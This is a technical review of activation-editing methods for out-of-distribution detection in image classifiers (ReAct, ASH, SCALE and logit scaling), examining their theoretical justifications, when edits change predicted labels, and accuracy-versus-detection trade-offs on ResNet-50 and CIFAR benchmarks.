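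Each rule has one setting to choose. Sun and colleagues tried seven percentiles for ReAct and picked one using images of random noise in place of real OOD images. The choice matters a good deal. Average FPR95 was 31.43% at the 90th percentile, 44.57% at the 99th and 74.62% at the 65th, which is worse than no clipping. Djurisic and colleagues reported their sweep for ASH-S on the four test sets themselves, which could make the best figure a little optimistic. But FPR95 stayed between 22.80% and 24.56% for every value they listed from p = 85 to p = 94, so any such effect must be small.

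*Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines activation shaping with a distance score and reports an FPR95 4.91 points lower than SCALE's. The shaping component did well on iNaturalist, SUN and Places but worse on Textures, where the distance component compensated.

### ReAct's explanation: a few units respond too strongly

Sun and colleagues developed ReAct after plotting the average activation of each of the 2,048 penultimate units in a ResNet-50 over all images in a dataset. The averages were nearly the same across units for ImageNet, but varied much more for OOD datasets, where a minority of units had very high averages. Those units can push up the logits and make an unfamiliar image look familiar.

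Part of this contrast may come from the averaging. ImageNet has 1,000 varied classes, so a unit that responds strongly to dogs activates only weakly on most of the dataset. The iNaturalist test set contains only plants, and any set that narrow would probably produce uneven averages, even if all its images were in-distribution. However, the measurements on individual images described below do support the pattern for this network.

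The theory models an ID activation as max(0, X), where X is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. This is a rectified Gaussian, which imitates the ReLU operation that sets negative responses to zero. For OOD activations, X has a skewed distribution that peaks at the same μ. A skewness parameter ε, which is negative here, stretches the upper side by a factor s = 1 − ε and shrinks the lower side. With d = (c − μ)/(sσ), the average amount that clipping removes is

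E[h − min(h, c)] = s · [sσ · φ(d) − (c − μ) · (1 − Φ(d))]

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal. Setting s = 1 gives the ID case.

If μ = 0.5, σ = 0.5 and c = 1, clipping removes 0.042 from the average ID activation. With ε = −0.4 and the same σ, it removes 0.137 from the average OOD activation, and if σ is also twice as large for OOD images, it removes 0.481. Skew and greater spread in OOD activations therefore both make clipping reduce them more than ID activations.

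If ReAct lowers each OOD activation by δ more on average than each ID activation, then the logit of class k falls by an extra δ times the sum of that class's weights. This lowers OOD logits more than ID logits as long as each class's weights have a positive sum. Sun and colleagues treat that condition as harmless, because adding the same constant to every weight makes the sums positive without changing the softmax probabilities. But adding the constant also raises the energy score by an amount that grows with the image's total activation, so the argument works better for softmax confidence than for energy, the score ReAct normally uses. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in practice ReAct worked without any such adjustment to the weights.

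The theory also covers only averages. Lower average OOD logits don't guarantee a better ranking of individual images, because the ranking also depends on how widely the scores vary.

Batch normalization may partly explain why OOD images produce these peaks. It rescales each unit with a mean and variance estimated from ID training images, and these statistics are wrong for OOD images. When Sun and colleagues replaced them with statistics computed from a batch of OOD images, the peaks disappeared, and AUROC on iNaturalist reached 99.59%, compared with 96.22% for ReAct and 89.95% for plain energy. This replacement can't be used as a detector, because it requires knowing in advance which images are OOD. Batch normalization also can't be the full explanation, because networks trained with two other kinds of normalization showed similar peaks. ReAct reduced average FPR95 from 66.28% to 51.58% for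 one and from 50.34% to 26.80% for the other.

Clipping has to happen late in the network. Clipping after the third of a ResNet-50's four main blocks raised the average FPR95 to 63.87%. Earlier layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, which are similar in familiar and unfamiliar images.

### SCALE's explanation: ID activation is spread more evenly

Djurisic and colleagues had no firm explanation for why ASH works and published an open call for one. Xu and colleagues argued in response that all of ASH's benefit comes from the scaling and that the pruning does harm.

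Their Proposition 3.1 compares the share of an image's activation that its largest units hold, Q_p / Q, for ID and OOD images. It makes two assumptions. Activations follow rectified Gaussians, independently from unit to unit, and the ratio of mean to standard deviation is higher for ID images:

μ_ID / σ_ID > μ_OOD / σ_OOD

According to the proposition, the largest activations make up a smaller share of the total for ID images than for OOD images, for some range of percentiles. Since r is the inverse of that share, r is larger for ID images, and multiplying by exp(r) raises their activations more. Pruning removes the fraction 1 − Q_p / Q, which is also larger for ID images, so it should lower ID scores towards OOD scores.

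The published proof makes some doubtful approximations. It drops a term from the average activation on the grounds that σ is very small. It also replaces 1/(1 + x) with 1 − x, where x = C(p) · σ/μ. This is accurate only when x is small, but the proof then requires C(p) to be large. If μ = σ and p = 85, x is about 1.55, so 1/(1 + x) is about 0.39, while 1 − x is about −0.55.

The conclusion nevertheless follows from the assumptions. Write γ for μ/σ. For a percentile above the share of activations that are exactly zero, the known averages of a rectified and a truncated Gaussian give

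r = (γΦ(γ) + φ(γ)) / ((1 − p) · (γ + C(p)))

C(p) = φ(q) / (1 − p)

where p is now a fraction and q is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. The only remaining approximation is to replace sums over many units with their expected values. Differentiating with respect to γ shows that r rises with γ whenever C(p) exceeds φ(γ)/Φ(γ), which is true for every percentile above the share of zeros. With p = 0.85, for example, r is 2.83 when γ = 1 and 2.26 when γ = 0.5. SCALE would multiply the first image's activations by 16.9 and the second's by 9.6.

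This formula doesn't explain why SCALE works best at a particular percentile, though. On a benchmark with near-OOD images, its AUROC was 79.31% at p = 65, 81.36% at p = 85 and 73.40% at p = 95. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to a rapid fall in C(p) beyond about p = 95, but C(p) as they define it only rises, from 1.55 at p = 85 to 2.06 at p = 95 and 2.67 at p = 99. They also mention a more convincing reason, which is that r depends on too few numbers to be reliable. At p = 95, only about 102 of the 2,048 units remain above the threshold.

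Scaling affects the energy score in a fairly simple way. Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026), in *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that as the multiplier grows, the largest logit makes up more and more of the energy score, if the constants bₖ are zero. On a ResNet-50 with SCALE, its share averaged 99.9% or more for both ID and OOD images. So SCALE's score is close to exp(r) times the largest original logit, and if that logit is positive, ranking images by the score is nearly the same as ranking them by

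r + log(maxₖ zₖ)

SCALE combines a familiar logit score with a measure of how evenly the activation is spread. The exponential determines how strongly that measure affects the score. Raising r from 2.3 to 2.8 multiplies the score by 1.65 when the scaling factor is exp(r), but by only 1.22 when it is r. When Djurisic and colleagues used r instead of exp(r) in ASH-S, the average FPR95 rose from 22.80% to 36.72%, which suggests that r carries a lot of useful information on this network.

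### Do real activations meet the assumptions?

Xu and colleagues checked both assumptions on the ImageNet ResNet-50. A chi-square test of the Gaussian shape gave average p-values from 0.083 to 0.296 across ImageNet and five OOD sets, all above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The test therefore didn't detect a departure from the Gaussian shape, but this doesn't show that there is none. A ResNet-50 also applies its ReLU before the final averaging, so a penultimate feature is the mean of 49 rectified values. The ratio μ/σ was higher for ImageNet than for every OOD set, as the proposition requires. Kim and colleagues likewise found r clearly larger for ID images on a ResNet-50.

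The ratio condition failed, however, in three of the four main setups of the OpenOOD benchmark when Guglielmo and Masana (2026) tested it in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The four setups use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and full ImageNet as ID data. The condition failed even though all four networks have non-negative penultimate features. In those three setups, the largest units held a bigger share of the activation in ID images than in OOD images for most percentiles, the reverse of what SCALE's explanation requires.

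SCALE's results only partly follow this pattern. On CIFAR-10 it lowered AUROC from energy's 90.00% to 85.18%, as expected if the condition fails. But Guglielmo and Masana also measured a rise from 87.51% to 90.29% on the 200-class subset. Judging by the measurements by Xu and colleagues, the condition presumably held only on full ImageNet, so SCALE seems able to help without it. This may be partly because the percentile can be tuned to a range where r still differs in the right direction.

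The claim that pruning hurts is less well supported. Xu and colleagues show AUROC falling steadily as pruning without scaling gets stronger. But ASH-P, which only prunes, cut the average FPR95 on the four-set test from 58.41% to 50.32% and raised AUROC by almost three points. Guglielmo and Masana found that ASH-P at its best percentile also raised AUROC on full ImageNet, from 84.03% to 85.44%. These gains are modest, but they are inconsistent with the theory that pruning is purely harmful.

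The argument's likely gap is treating the total activation as a stand-in for the logits. A logit is a weighted sum with positive and negative weights, and hundreds of weak activations can add noise to it without adding much evidence for any class. Sun and Li make this case for DICE and prove that removing unimportant weights reduces how much the output varies on OOD data. Pruning weak activations could help in the same way. Once the activations are scaled, keeping the weak ones seems slightly better on this network, since SCALE beats ASH-S on every set in the table except Textures.

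### Why cutting and keeping large activations can both help

A second feature vector helps resolve the apparent contradiction. Let u = (1.5, 1.2, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6). Its activations sum to 6.0, as do those of h, but they are spread more evenly, so r is 2.22 instead of 1.5. The table shows the total activation of each vector after each edit.

| Rule | Peaked vector h | Even vector u |
|---|---|---|
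| No edit | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| ReAct | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| ASH-P | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| ASH-B | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| ASH-S | 17.9 | 24.9 |
| SCALE | 26.9 | 55.4 |

ReAct, ASH-S and SCALE all leave the even vector with more activation than the peaked one. ReAct cuts off the peak. ASH-S and SCALE keep it, but it makes Q_p large and r small, so the whole vector gets a smaller multiplier. Kim and colleagues make the same connection between the methods: r falls when activation is concentrated in a few units, and ReAct had reported such peaks in OOD images. The multiplier is therefore the decisive part of ASH-S, and a large surviving activation doesn't by itself make an image look in-distribution.

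The two approaches still differ in that ReAct's ceiling is an absolute level, while r depends only on the activations' relative sizes. If every activation in h were a third as large, none would exceed 1.0 and ReAct would change nothing, but r would still be 1.5. That may be why ReAct improves only modestly on energy for Textures (47.30% against 53.72%) while ASH-S reaches 11.93%, although nobody seems to have tested this directly.

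There is better evidence that ASH-S needs a threshold relative to each image. When Djurisic and colleagues replaced the per-image threshold with a single value computed from the training data, the average FPR95 at p = 90 rose from 22.80% to 54.74%. With a fixed threshold, an image with strong activations overall has more of them above the threshold, which makes r smaller. The edit therefore penalizes images with strong activations, which ID images often have.

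Applying ReAct and then ASH-S gave an average FPR95 of 24.88%, better than ReAct alone but slightly worse than ASH-S alone. The combination would probably have beaten both if the two methods used separate information.

The two explanations disagree about the size of OOD activations. In the ReAct example with ε = −0.4 and equal σ, the average activation is 0.54 for ID images and 0.82 for OOD images, because the skew raises the OOD average. Xu and colleagues assume that ID activations have a higher mean than OOD activations and the same spread. These descriptions can't both be true of one network. But Proposition 3.1 requires only that the ratio μ/σ be higher for ID images, so a larger OOD spread with the same mean would also satisfy it.

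OOD images don't always have stronger peak activations than ID images. Guglielmo and Masana sorted each image's activations by size and compared them with the average sorted profile of ID images. The largest OOD activations were stronger than the largest ID ones on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, as ReAct assumes, but weaker on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18.

They then tried lowering only the activations above the ID profile at the same rank and, separately, raising only those below it. Lowering increased the average AUROC by 2.01 points on ImageNet and 1.53 on CIFAR-10, while raising increased it by 2.17 and 0.13 points, respectively. Limiting strong activations therefore helped on CIFAR-10 even though the OOD peaks there were weaker to begin with. In each case, the energy scores became less spread out. On ImageNet, lowering the high activations cut the standard deviation of the ID scores from 4.38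 to 3.29. If the average ID and OOD scores stay about as far apart, less spread means less overlap. This doesn't require OOD images to have any particular activation pattern.

### Random activations still help

ASH-B's performance is hard to account for with any explanation based on total activation. It leaves each image's total unchanged, yet its average FPR95 of 22.73% is as good as that of ASH-S. The rule does include some implicit scaling, because Q / n equals the average surviving activation multiplied by r, but this only restores the activation that pruning removed from the total.

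Djurisic and colleagues also tested a more extreme variant, ASH-RAND, which prunes each image's activations as before, then replaces each remaining one with a random number between 0 and 10. At p = 65, the average FPR95 was 45.37% and the AUROC 90.80%, compared with 58.41% and 86.17% for energy on the unedited features. The gain shrank with heavier pruning. At p = 90, AUROC was still higher than energy's, at 87.88%, but FPR95 was slightly worse, at 59.35%.

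At p = 65, about 717 of the 2,048 units survive, and their random values add up to roughly 3,600 for every image, ID or OOD. The edit removes the original total, the peak heights and the value of r, and keeps only which units were among the most active. That information alone gives better detection than the energy score computed on the full set of activations.

A natural reading is that training gives the units that respond most to a goldfish large positive weights for "goldfish", so switching them on at almost any strength gives that class a high logit. The most active units for an unfamiliar image are more likely to favour several classes at once, so no single logit gets as high. Neither ReAct's theory nor Proposition 3.1 includes this effect, since both treat the units as interchangeable. The activation values still matter, because ASH-B keeps the same units as ASH-RAND at p = 65 and has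 half its FPR95. Removing the random noise must explain some of that difference and restoring each image's total activation may explain some too, but the experiment can't separate the two.

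## When an edit can change the predicted class

Simple algebra is enough to work out when ReAct, ASH and SCALE can change an image's top class, and how a system can keep the original label when they do.

### Clipping and pruning hurt different classes

Suppose the last layer has three features and two classes. Class A has weights (1, 0, 0), class B has weights (0, 1, 1), and both constants are zero. A's logit is the first feature, and B's is the sum of the other two.

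| Edit | Original features | Original logits (A, B) | Label | Edited features | Edited logits (A, B) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip at 1 | (3, 1, 1) | 3, 2 | A | (1, 1, 1) | 1, 2 | B |
| Keep only the largest | (1.5, 1, 1) | 1.5, 2 | B | (1.5, 0, 0) | 1.5, 0 | A |

Clipping changes the first image's label, A, because A's whole logit comes from one large activation. Pruning changes the second image's label, B, because B's logit comes from two moderate activations. Swapping the edits changes neither label, because pruning leaves the first image with logits of 3 for A and 0 for B, and clipping leaves the second with 1 for A and 2 for B.

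For any two classes, A's lead over B is

(w_A − w_B) · h + b_A − b_B

An edit that removes d = h − h̄ from the features reduces this lead by (w_A − w_B) · d, and B scores higher than A if the reduction is larger than the lead. In the first row, A's lead is 1 and the reduction is 2, so B ends up ahead by 1. The predicted class is most likely to change on images where the lead is small. The original prediction is also more likely to be wrong on those images, so some of the changes will correct errors.

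Edits change the predicted class of some real images. ReAct lowers ImageNet accuracy by 1.33 points, so it changes the predicted class of at least 665 of the 50,000 validation images. The true number is probably higher, because changes that cancel out or replace one wrong class with another don't affect accuracy.

ASH-B can change labels both by pruning the weak activations and by flattening the strong ones. If it prunes nothing, every feature becomes the image's average activation, and each class's logit is that average times the sum of the class's weights, plus the class's bias. The ranking of the classes then hardly depends on the image. Djurisic and colleagues found that this setting destroys the classifier.

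In *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) analyse how an edit affects the largest logit, assuming that the top class stays the same. They say they validated this assumption. In the clipping example, it would give an edited maximum of 1, which is A's new logit, but the actual maximum is 2 because B is now the top class. When the label changes, clipping lowers the score less than the analysis predicts.

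### Does SCALE guarantee the same label?

SCALE multiplies every feature by the same positive number. Xu and colleagues argue that this preserves the order of the logits, so the label and the accuracy are guaranteed to stay the same. But their own formula multiplies only the features, and adds the constants bₖ (usually called biases) afterwards. With a multiplier s, the logit of class k becomes

s(wₖ · h) + bₖ

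Dividing every logit by s doesn't affect their order, so SCALE ranks the classes by

wₖ · h + bₖ / s

The original network ranks them by wₖ · h + bₖ. SCALE therefore shrinks the influence of the biases, and a multiplier of 10 leaves them with a tenth of their original weight. The guarantee is exact for every possible image only if all the biases are equal. Otherwise, two close classes can change places:

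| | Class A | Class B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| wₖ · h | 2.0 | 1.8 | |
| Bias | 0 | 0.3 | |
| Original logit | 2.0 | 2.1 | B |
| Logit with s = e | 5.44 | 5.19 | A |

On a network with non-negative features, r is at least 1, so SCALE's multiplier is at least e ≈ 2.72. Here any multiplier above 1.5 would change the label.

A multiplier above 1 can change the predicted class only to one with a lower bias, and only if the top class leads that class by less than the difference in their biases. In the example, B leads by 0.1 but its bias is 0.3 higher, so it leads only because of its bias.

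Kim and colleagues correctly state that scaling leaves the predicted class unchanged "under the zero-bias assumption". *AdaSCALE* (Regmi, 2025) describes SCALE as preserving accuracy, but *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic, 2024) lists it among the methods that affect accuracy.

In practice the effect seems to be tiny. Xu and colleagues report the same accuracy to two decimals with and without SCALE: 76.18% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and 94.53% and 75.04% for DenseNet-101 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each CIFAR test set has 10,000 images, so 0.01 points is one image and the number of correct labels must be identical. On ImageNet, 0.01 points is about five images, so the number could differ slightly. Some labels may still have changed, but if many had, it's unlikely that the gains and losses would have cancelled on all three datasets.

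These datasets may also be an easy case. CIFAR has the same number of training images in every class, and ImageNet is close to balanced, so no class is likely to have a far higher bias than the others. A classifier trained on very uneven data, such as medical images in which most patients are healthy, could have biases that differ more. The measured results are weaker evidence for such a network, and its owner should compare the predicted labels before and after scaling.

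Scaling the logits after adding the biases makes the guarantee exact. The logit of class k is then s(wₖ · h + bₖ), and any positive s preserves the order. Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic's method LTS (logit scaling) does this, using the square of Q / Q_p as the multiplier. On the four-set test with a ResNet-50, LTS has an average FPR95 of 19.92%, compared with 20.05% for SCALE. The two methods also compute the multiplier differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scaling the biases, but it gives no sign that the exact guarantee worsens detection.

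### ASH-P, ASH-S and scaling in earlier layers

A footnote in the ASH paper has the same gap. ASH-S differs from ASH-P only in scaling the surviving activations, and Djurisic and colleagues conclude that their accuracy must be identical because scaling the last layer's input scales the logits. But scaling the input doesn't scale the biases. If the pruned features gave the products and biases in the table above, ASH-P would predict B and ASH-S would predict A. As with SCALE, the measured accuracies agree, with both variants getting 74.98% on ImageNet when they prune 90% of the activations.

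The footnote also says that scaling doesn't affect the softmax output, which is wrong even when all the biases are zero. Suppose there are two classes and one has a logit 0.5 higher than the other, giving it a softmax probability of 62%. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the difference to 5 and the probability to 99.3%. The predicted label stays the same, but anyone who reads the probability as confidence will see a much higher value.

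Scaling can reduce accuracy much more when it is applied earlier in the network. Djurisic and colleagues applied ASH near the end of the third of a ResNet-50's four main blocks and pruned 90% of the activations there. Accuracy was 75.36% with ASH-P, which only prunes, and 5.21% with ASH-S, which also scales the remaining activations.

The biases may explain this. After the third block, the features still pass through many batch normalization layers, each of which subtracts and adds fixed constants. A large multiplier changes the balance between the features and the constants at each one. Near the end of the fourth block, only a ReLU, the averaging step and the last layer remain. The ReLU and the averaging step pass a positive multiplier through unchanged, so the only constants left are the final biases. ASH-S at that position had an accuracy of 75.83%, close to the unedited network's 76.13%.

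### Taking the label from the original features

For ReAct, Sun and colleagues suggest labelling accepted images from the original features, a remedy that works for any of these edits. This doesn't affect detection, because the score still comes from the edited features. Sun and Li recommend the same approach for DICE, using the original last layer to label the images.

The implementation only has to keep a copy of h before editing it. In the clipping example, the system would compute the energy score from the edited logits, 1 and 2, and compare it with the threshold. It would output A, the label from the original logits, 3 and 2.

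For an edit to the penultimate features, the extra computation is one more pass through the last layer. With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, that takes 2,048 × 1,000 ≈ 2 million multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition). A full pass through a ResNet-50 takes roughly 4 billion, so the increase is about 0.05%. SCALE needs even less computation because the products wₖ · h are the same for both sets of logits, so the system can compute them once. It adds the biases to these products to get the label, and multiplies the products by s before adding the biases to get the score.

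An edit in an earlier layer costs more because every later layer then has two different inputs and has to run twice. Counting the multiply-adds in each part of a ResNet-50 gives the following:

| Position of the edit | Layers that run twice | Extra multiply-adds | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penultimate features | Last layer | 2 million | 0.05% |
| After the third main block | Fourth block and last layer | 0.8 billion | 20% |
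| After the first main block | Second to fourth blocks and last layer | 3.3 billion | 81% |

The system could skip the original path for images it rejects, but this saves little computation if most images are in-distribution, since the usual threshold accepts 95% of those.

### The case for a single pipeline

Djurisic and colleagues designed ASH so that the same edited logits provide both the label and the detection score. They argue that a detector shouldn't require "a cumbersome parallel setup" for the two tasks, and that ASH loses so little accuracy that it doesn't need one. Pruning 65% of the activations with ASH-S lowers ImageNet accuracy only from 76.13% to 76.01%. They also plot detection against accuracy for many methods and show that ASH has the best trade-off, because ReAct and DICE lose more accuracy when their edited logits supply the labels.

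Saving computation is a weak reason to take labels from edited penultimate features, because computing labels from the original features as well takes just one extra matrix multiplication. At the 90% pruning level that gives ASH-S its best detection, accuracy falls by 1.15 points, a net loss of 575 correct labels on the 50,000 validation images. Saving 0.05% of the computation does not justify that loss. If every method took its labels from the original features, all of them would have the same accuracy on a given network and differ only in detection, so the trade-off in the plot would disappear.

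A single pipeline would save much more computation if the edit came earlier in the network, but there is little reason to move ASH there because its detection gets worse. Its average FPR95 on the four-set test was 22.80% at the penultimate features, 34.69% near the end of the fourth block and 63.38% near the end of the third (using ASH-P there, since ASH-S failed). At the penultimate features, where detection is best, keeping the original label takes almost no extra computation.

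A better argument for the single pipeline is consistency. With separate paths, the system can accept an image because the edited logits strongly favour B, and then label it A. The accuracy guarantee still holds, but the evidence for accepting the image doesn't support its label. A cautious designer could have the system send such images to a person. This would be a second rejection rule, which would reject some ID images and need its own test.

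LTS avoids the disagreement because its scaled logits always have the same top class as the original logits. A single set of logits can therefore supply both the score and the original label, but the softmax probabilities must still come from the unscaled logits.

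## Experiments that measure accuracy as the edit gets stronger

Researchers apply an edit at several strengths to the same trained network and, at each strength, measure out-of-distribution detection and the accuracy of the edited network's labels. The accuracy losses below apply only to systems that take their labels from the edited network.

### ReAct: lowering the ceiling

ReAct's edit gets stronger as its ceiling c is lowered. The table adds accuracy to the results for the seven percentiles that Sun and colleagues tried for c on their ImageNet ResNet-50. Detection is averaged over the four out-of-distribution test sets.

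| Percentile | Ceiling c | Accuracy | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | none | 75.08% | 58.41% | 86.17% |
| 99th | 2.25 | 75.12% | 44.57% | 90.45% |
| 95th | 1.50 | 74.76% | 35.39% | 92.39% |
| 90th | 1.00 | 73.75% | 31.43% | 92.95% |
| 85th | 0.84 | 72.91% | 34.08% | 92.05% |
| 80th | 0.72 | 71.93% | 41.51% | 89.54% |
| 65th | 0.50 | 67.14% | 74.62% | 74.14% |
| 10th | 0.06 | 1.22% | 74.70% | 57.55% |

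With the threshold at the 99th percentile, ReAct caps only about 20 of the 2,048 activations in an average ID image. This gives half of the largest reduction in FPR95, and the network classifies 20 more of the 50,000 images correctly. A very mild edit therefore seems to improve detection on this network without lowering accuracy.

Lowering the percentile from the 99th to the 90th improves detection but reduces accuracy. The 95th percentile achieves 85% of the largest FPR95 reduction with about a quarter of the accuracy loss at the 90th. Going from the 95th to the 90th lowers FPR95 by another 3.96 points and accuracy by another 1.01 points. If a wrong label and an accepted OOD image are equally bad, this change is worthwhile only when the system sees at least about one OOD image for every four ID images. Sun and colleagues chose the 90th percentile based only on detection performance.

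Accuracy and detection both get worse when the clipping threshold is below the 90th percentile. At the 65th, ReAct detects OOD images less well than the plain energy score, although the network still labels two-thirds of ID images correctly. At the 10th, about nine in ten activations are clipped to the same value, so all images have nearly the same features, and accuracy is 1.22%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. Between the 65th and 10th percentiles, FPR95 hardly changes while AUROC drops by almost 17 points, so FPR95 alone would greatly understate the decline in detection.

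### ASH: pruning more activations

With ASH, the strength of the edit is the percentage of activations it sets to zero. Djurisic and colleagues used a ResNet-50 whose accuracy was 76.13% without the edit. With ASH-P and ASH-S, its accuracy was 76.01% at 65% pruning, 74.98% at 90% and about 65% at 99%. The accuracy at 99% is surprisingly high, since the classifier has only about 20 activations left to distinguish 1,000 classes.

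The label evidently depends far more on the strong activations than on the weak ones. Setting the weakest 1,331 activations to zero reduced the number of correct labels by 60, while capping the strongest 205 or so, as ReAct does at the 90th percentile, reduced it by 665.

ASH-S had an average FPR95 of 31.64% at 70% pruning, 22.80% at 90% and 40.49% at 99%. As with ReAct, strengthening the edit at first improves detection while reducing accuracy, and then worsens both. At 99% pruning, ASH-S has lost 11 points of accuracy but still beats plain energy on both FPR95 and AUROC, whereas ReAct at the 65th percentile has lost 8 points and detects worse than energy. The size of the accuracy loss is therefore not a reliable guide to whether detection still works.

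ASH-B's accuracy rises rather than falls as pruning increases from 50% to 90%, and it is highest at 80% to 90% pruning. Djurisic and colleagues explain that lighter pruning leaves more activations for ASH-B to flatten.

ASH-B detects best at fairly light pruning, but its accuracy rises as pruning gets heavier. FPR95 was 22.39% at 70% pruning, 24.04% at 80% and 27.58% at 90%. The main results use 65%, where FPR95 was 22.73% and accuracy was 74.12%. Pruning 70% would probably have been slightly better on both.

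The experiments at 65% pruning also show how much the strength of each surviving activation matters for the label. All the variants keep the same 717 units in each image and differ only in the values they give them:

| Values of the surviving units | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original values (ASH-P), or all scaled by one factor (ASH-S) | 76.01% |
| One constant (ASH-B) | 74.12% |
| Random numbers from 0 to 10 (ASH-RAND) | 72.16% |

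Discarding the weak activations lowers accuracy by 0.12 points, setting the rest to a single value lowers it by another 1.89, and randomising them lowers it by a further 1.96. Even with random values, the network keeps about 95% of its original accuracy. Its choice of label depends mostly on which units respond strongly and much less on how strongly each one responds.

ASH-RAND's accuracy also rises with heavier pruning, from 72.16% at 65% pruning to 73.57% at 80%, and then levels off. This may be because fewer units survive, so each logit includes fewer random numbers.

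### Editing earlier layers

Djurisic and colleagues also moved ASH to the end of each of the ResNet-50's four main blocks, just before the block's last ReLU.

| Position | Rule and pruning | Accuracy | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | ASH-P, 90% | 28.57% | 93.55% | 59.46% |
| Second block | ASH-P, 90% | 62.78% | 70.45% | 81.45% |
| Third block | ASH-P, 90% | 75.36% | 63.38% | 85.83% |
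| Third block | ASH-S, 70% | 19.32% | 97.72% | 49.50% |
| Third block | ASH-S, 90% | 5.21% | 98.51% | 41.39% |
| Fourth block | ASH-S, 90% | 75.83% | 34.69% | 92.11% |
| Fourth block | ASH-B, 90% | 75.70% | 33.74% | 92.37% |
| Penultimate features | ASH-S, 90% | 74.98% | 22.80% | 95.12% |

Pruning does the most damage in the first block, where later layers have to build every object from the simple patterns that remain. In the third block, scaling causes the harm. With 90% pruning there, ASH-S has an AUROC well below 50%, so it tends to score OOD images as more familiar than ID images. Reducing the pruning to 70% raises the AUROC only to about chance.

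The results in Djurisic and colleagues' paper support their claim that the penultimate features are the best place to apply ASH for detection, but not for accuracy. Accuracy with ASH-S at the penultimate features is 0.85 points lower than with ASH-S at the end of the fourth block, and lower even than with ASH-P in the third block.

The same pruning percentage is probably a milder edit in the fourth block than after average pooling. The network has not yet averaged its 7 × 7 maps there, so ASH prunes from 100,352 values instead of 2,048. A unit can lose most of its 49 positions and still contribute to the average. Some of the pruned values are also negative, so the ReLU would have set them to zero anyway.

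Sun and colleagues tested ReAct's clipping at different points in the network, but they measured only detection. Average FPR95 was 84.83% with clipping after the first block and 76.25% after the second. Both are worse than with no clipping, so the effect of early clipping on accuracy matters little in practice.

### Plotting accuracy against detection

Djurisic and colleagues plot accuracy against average AUROC, with each point showing one method at one setting. One point dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The points that no other point dominates form the Pareto frontier.

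On ResNet-50, ASH-S at 90% pruning has an accuracy of 74.98% and an AUROC of 95.12%. It dominates ASH-B at 65% pruning, which is lower on both measures, at 74.12% and 95.06%. Plain energy has an AUROC of only 86.17% but keeps the full 76.13% accuracy, so ASH-S doesn't dominate it. Moving along a frontier trades one measure for the other, and the plot doesn't show how much accuracy a user should give up for a point of AUROC.

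The frontier also depends on which settings are plotted. The plot includes several pruning levels for ASH but only one setting for ReAct. At the 99th percentile, ReAct had an AUROC of 90.45% with no accuracy loss, so it might have been on the frontier, between energy and the ASH settings, if it had been plotted.

A new method, SCALE, can also remove the trade-off. On the same four-set test, Xu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 95.71% for SCALE, with an accuracy of 76.12% both before and after the edit. SCALE therefore beats ASH-S at ASH-S's preferred setting on both AUROC and accuracy, so a user of this ResNet-50 doesn't need to give up accuracy for better average AUROC.

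On MobileNetV2, a smaller network, there was still some trade-off between detection and accuracy among the methods that Djurisic and colleagues plotted. DICE combined with ReAct had the highest AUROC, 92.68%, but ASH-B preserved more accuracy with an AUROC of 92.13%.

### Why ReAct's reported loss varies

ReAct's accuracy loss on ImageNet is 1.33 points in its own paper and 2.38 points in the ASH paper. Both papers give the accuracy with ReAct as 73.75%, but the ReAct paper subtracts it from an unedited accuracy of 75.08%, and the ASH paper subtracts it from 76.13%, the accuracy of its own unedited network. Because the two 73.75% figures match to the last digit, the ASH paper almost certainly took its figure from the ReAct paper.

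The loss of 1.33 points is the right one to use because it compares two accuracies from the same experiment. The other 1.05 points are the difference between the two unedited accuracies.

That gap may come from image preparation. Sun and colleagues report resizing test images to 224 × 224 pixels, whereas PyTorch's standard procedure includes a central crop. Nobody seems to have checked whether this accounts for the whole gap. Another sign that the two set-ups differed is that the plain energy score had an average FPR95 of 57.47% when Djurisic and colleagues ran it themselves, compared with 58.41% in the ReAct paper.

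Xu and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, with one unedited accuracy for all methods.

| Experiment | Unedited accuracy | Loss with ReAct | Loss with ASH-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 75.08% | 1.33 points | not tested |
| Djurisic and colleagues | 76.13% | 2.38 points (mismatched) | 1.15 points |
| Xu and colleagues | 76.18% | 0.60 points | 0.67 points |

On this network, there is little evidence that ASH preserves accuracy much better than ReAct. In the ASH paper, ReAct appears to lose twice as much accuracy as ASH-S, but with matched baselines ReAct loses 1.33 points and ASH-S loses 1.15. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, ReAct loses slightly less than ASH-S.

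ASH still has the advantage in detection after the correction. Even with ReAct's accuracy raised by 1.05 percentage points, to 74.80%, ASH-S at 90% pruning dominates ReAct in the plot.

Both losses are smaller in the last row at least partly because the edits were milder. Xu and colleagues ran ASH-S at 85% pruning instead of 90%. Their benchmark chooses settings on a separate set of OOD images. ReAct's loss of 0.60 points would fit a ceiling between the 90th and 95th percentiles in the original sweep.

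A difference of a few hundredths of a percentage point between two papers means little, because it could easily come from software or image preparation. Xu and colleagues list the accuracy of the pretrained ResNet-50 with SCALE as 76.12%, 76.13% and 76.18% in three different tables.

### SCALE's sweep, and the loss on CIFAR-100

In SCALE, the percentile p affects only the size of the multiplier. Xu and colleagues varied p from 65 to 95 and reported detection at each value but only one accuracy, 76.18%. SCALE can change some labels when the final biases are unequal, but even a very strong edit has a limited effect, because the labels approach those of the same network without its final biases as the multiplier grows. ReAct and ASH have no comparable limit, since a strong enough edit destroys the features.

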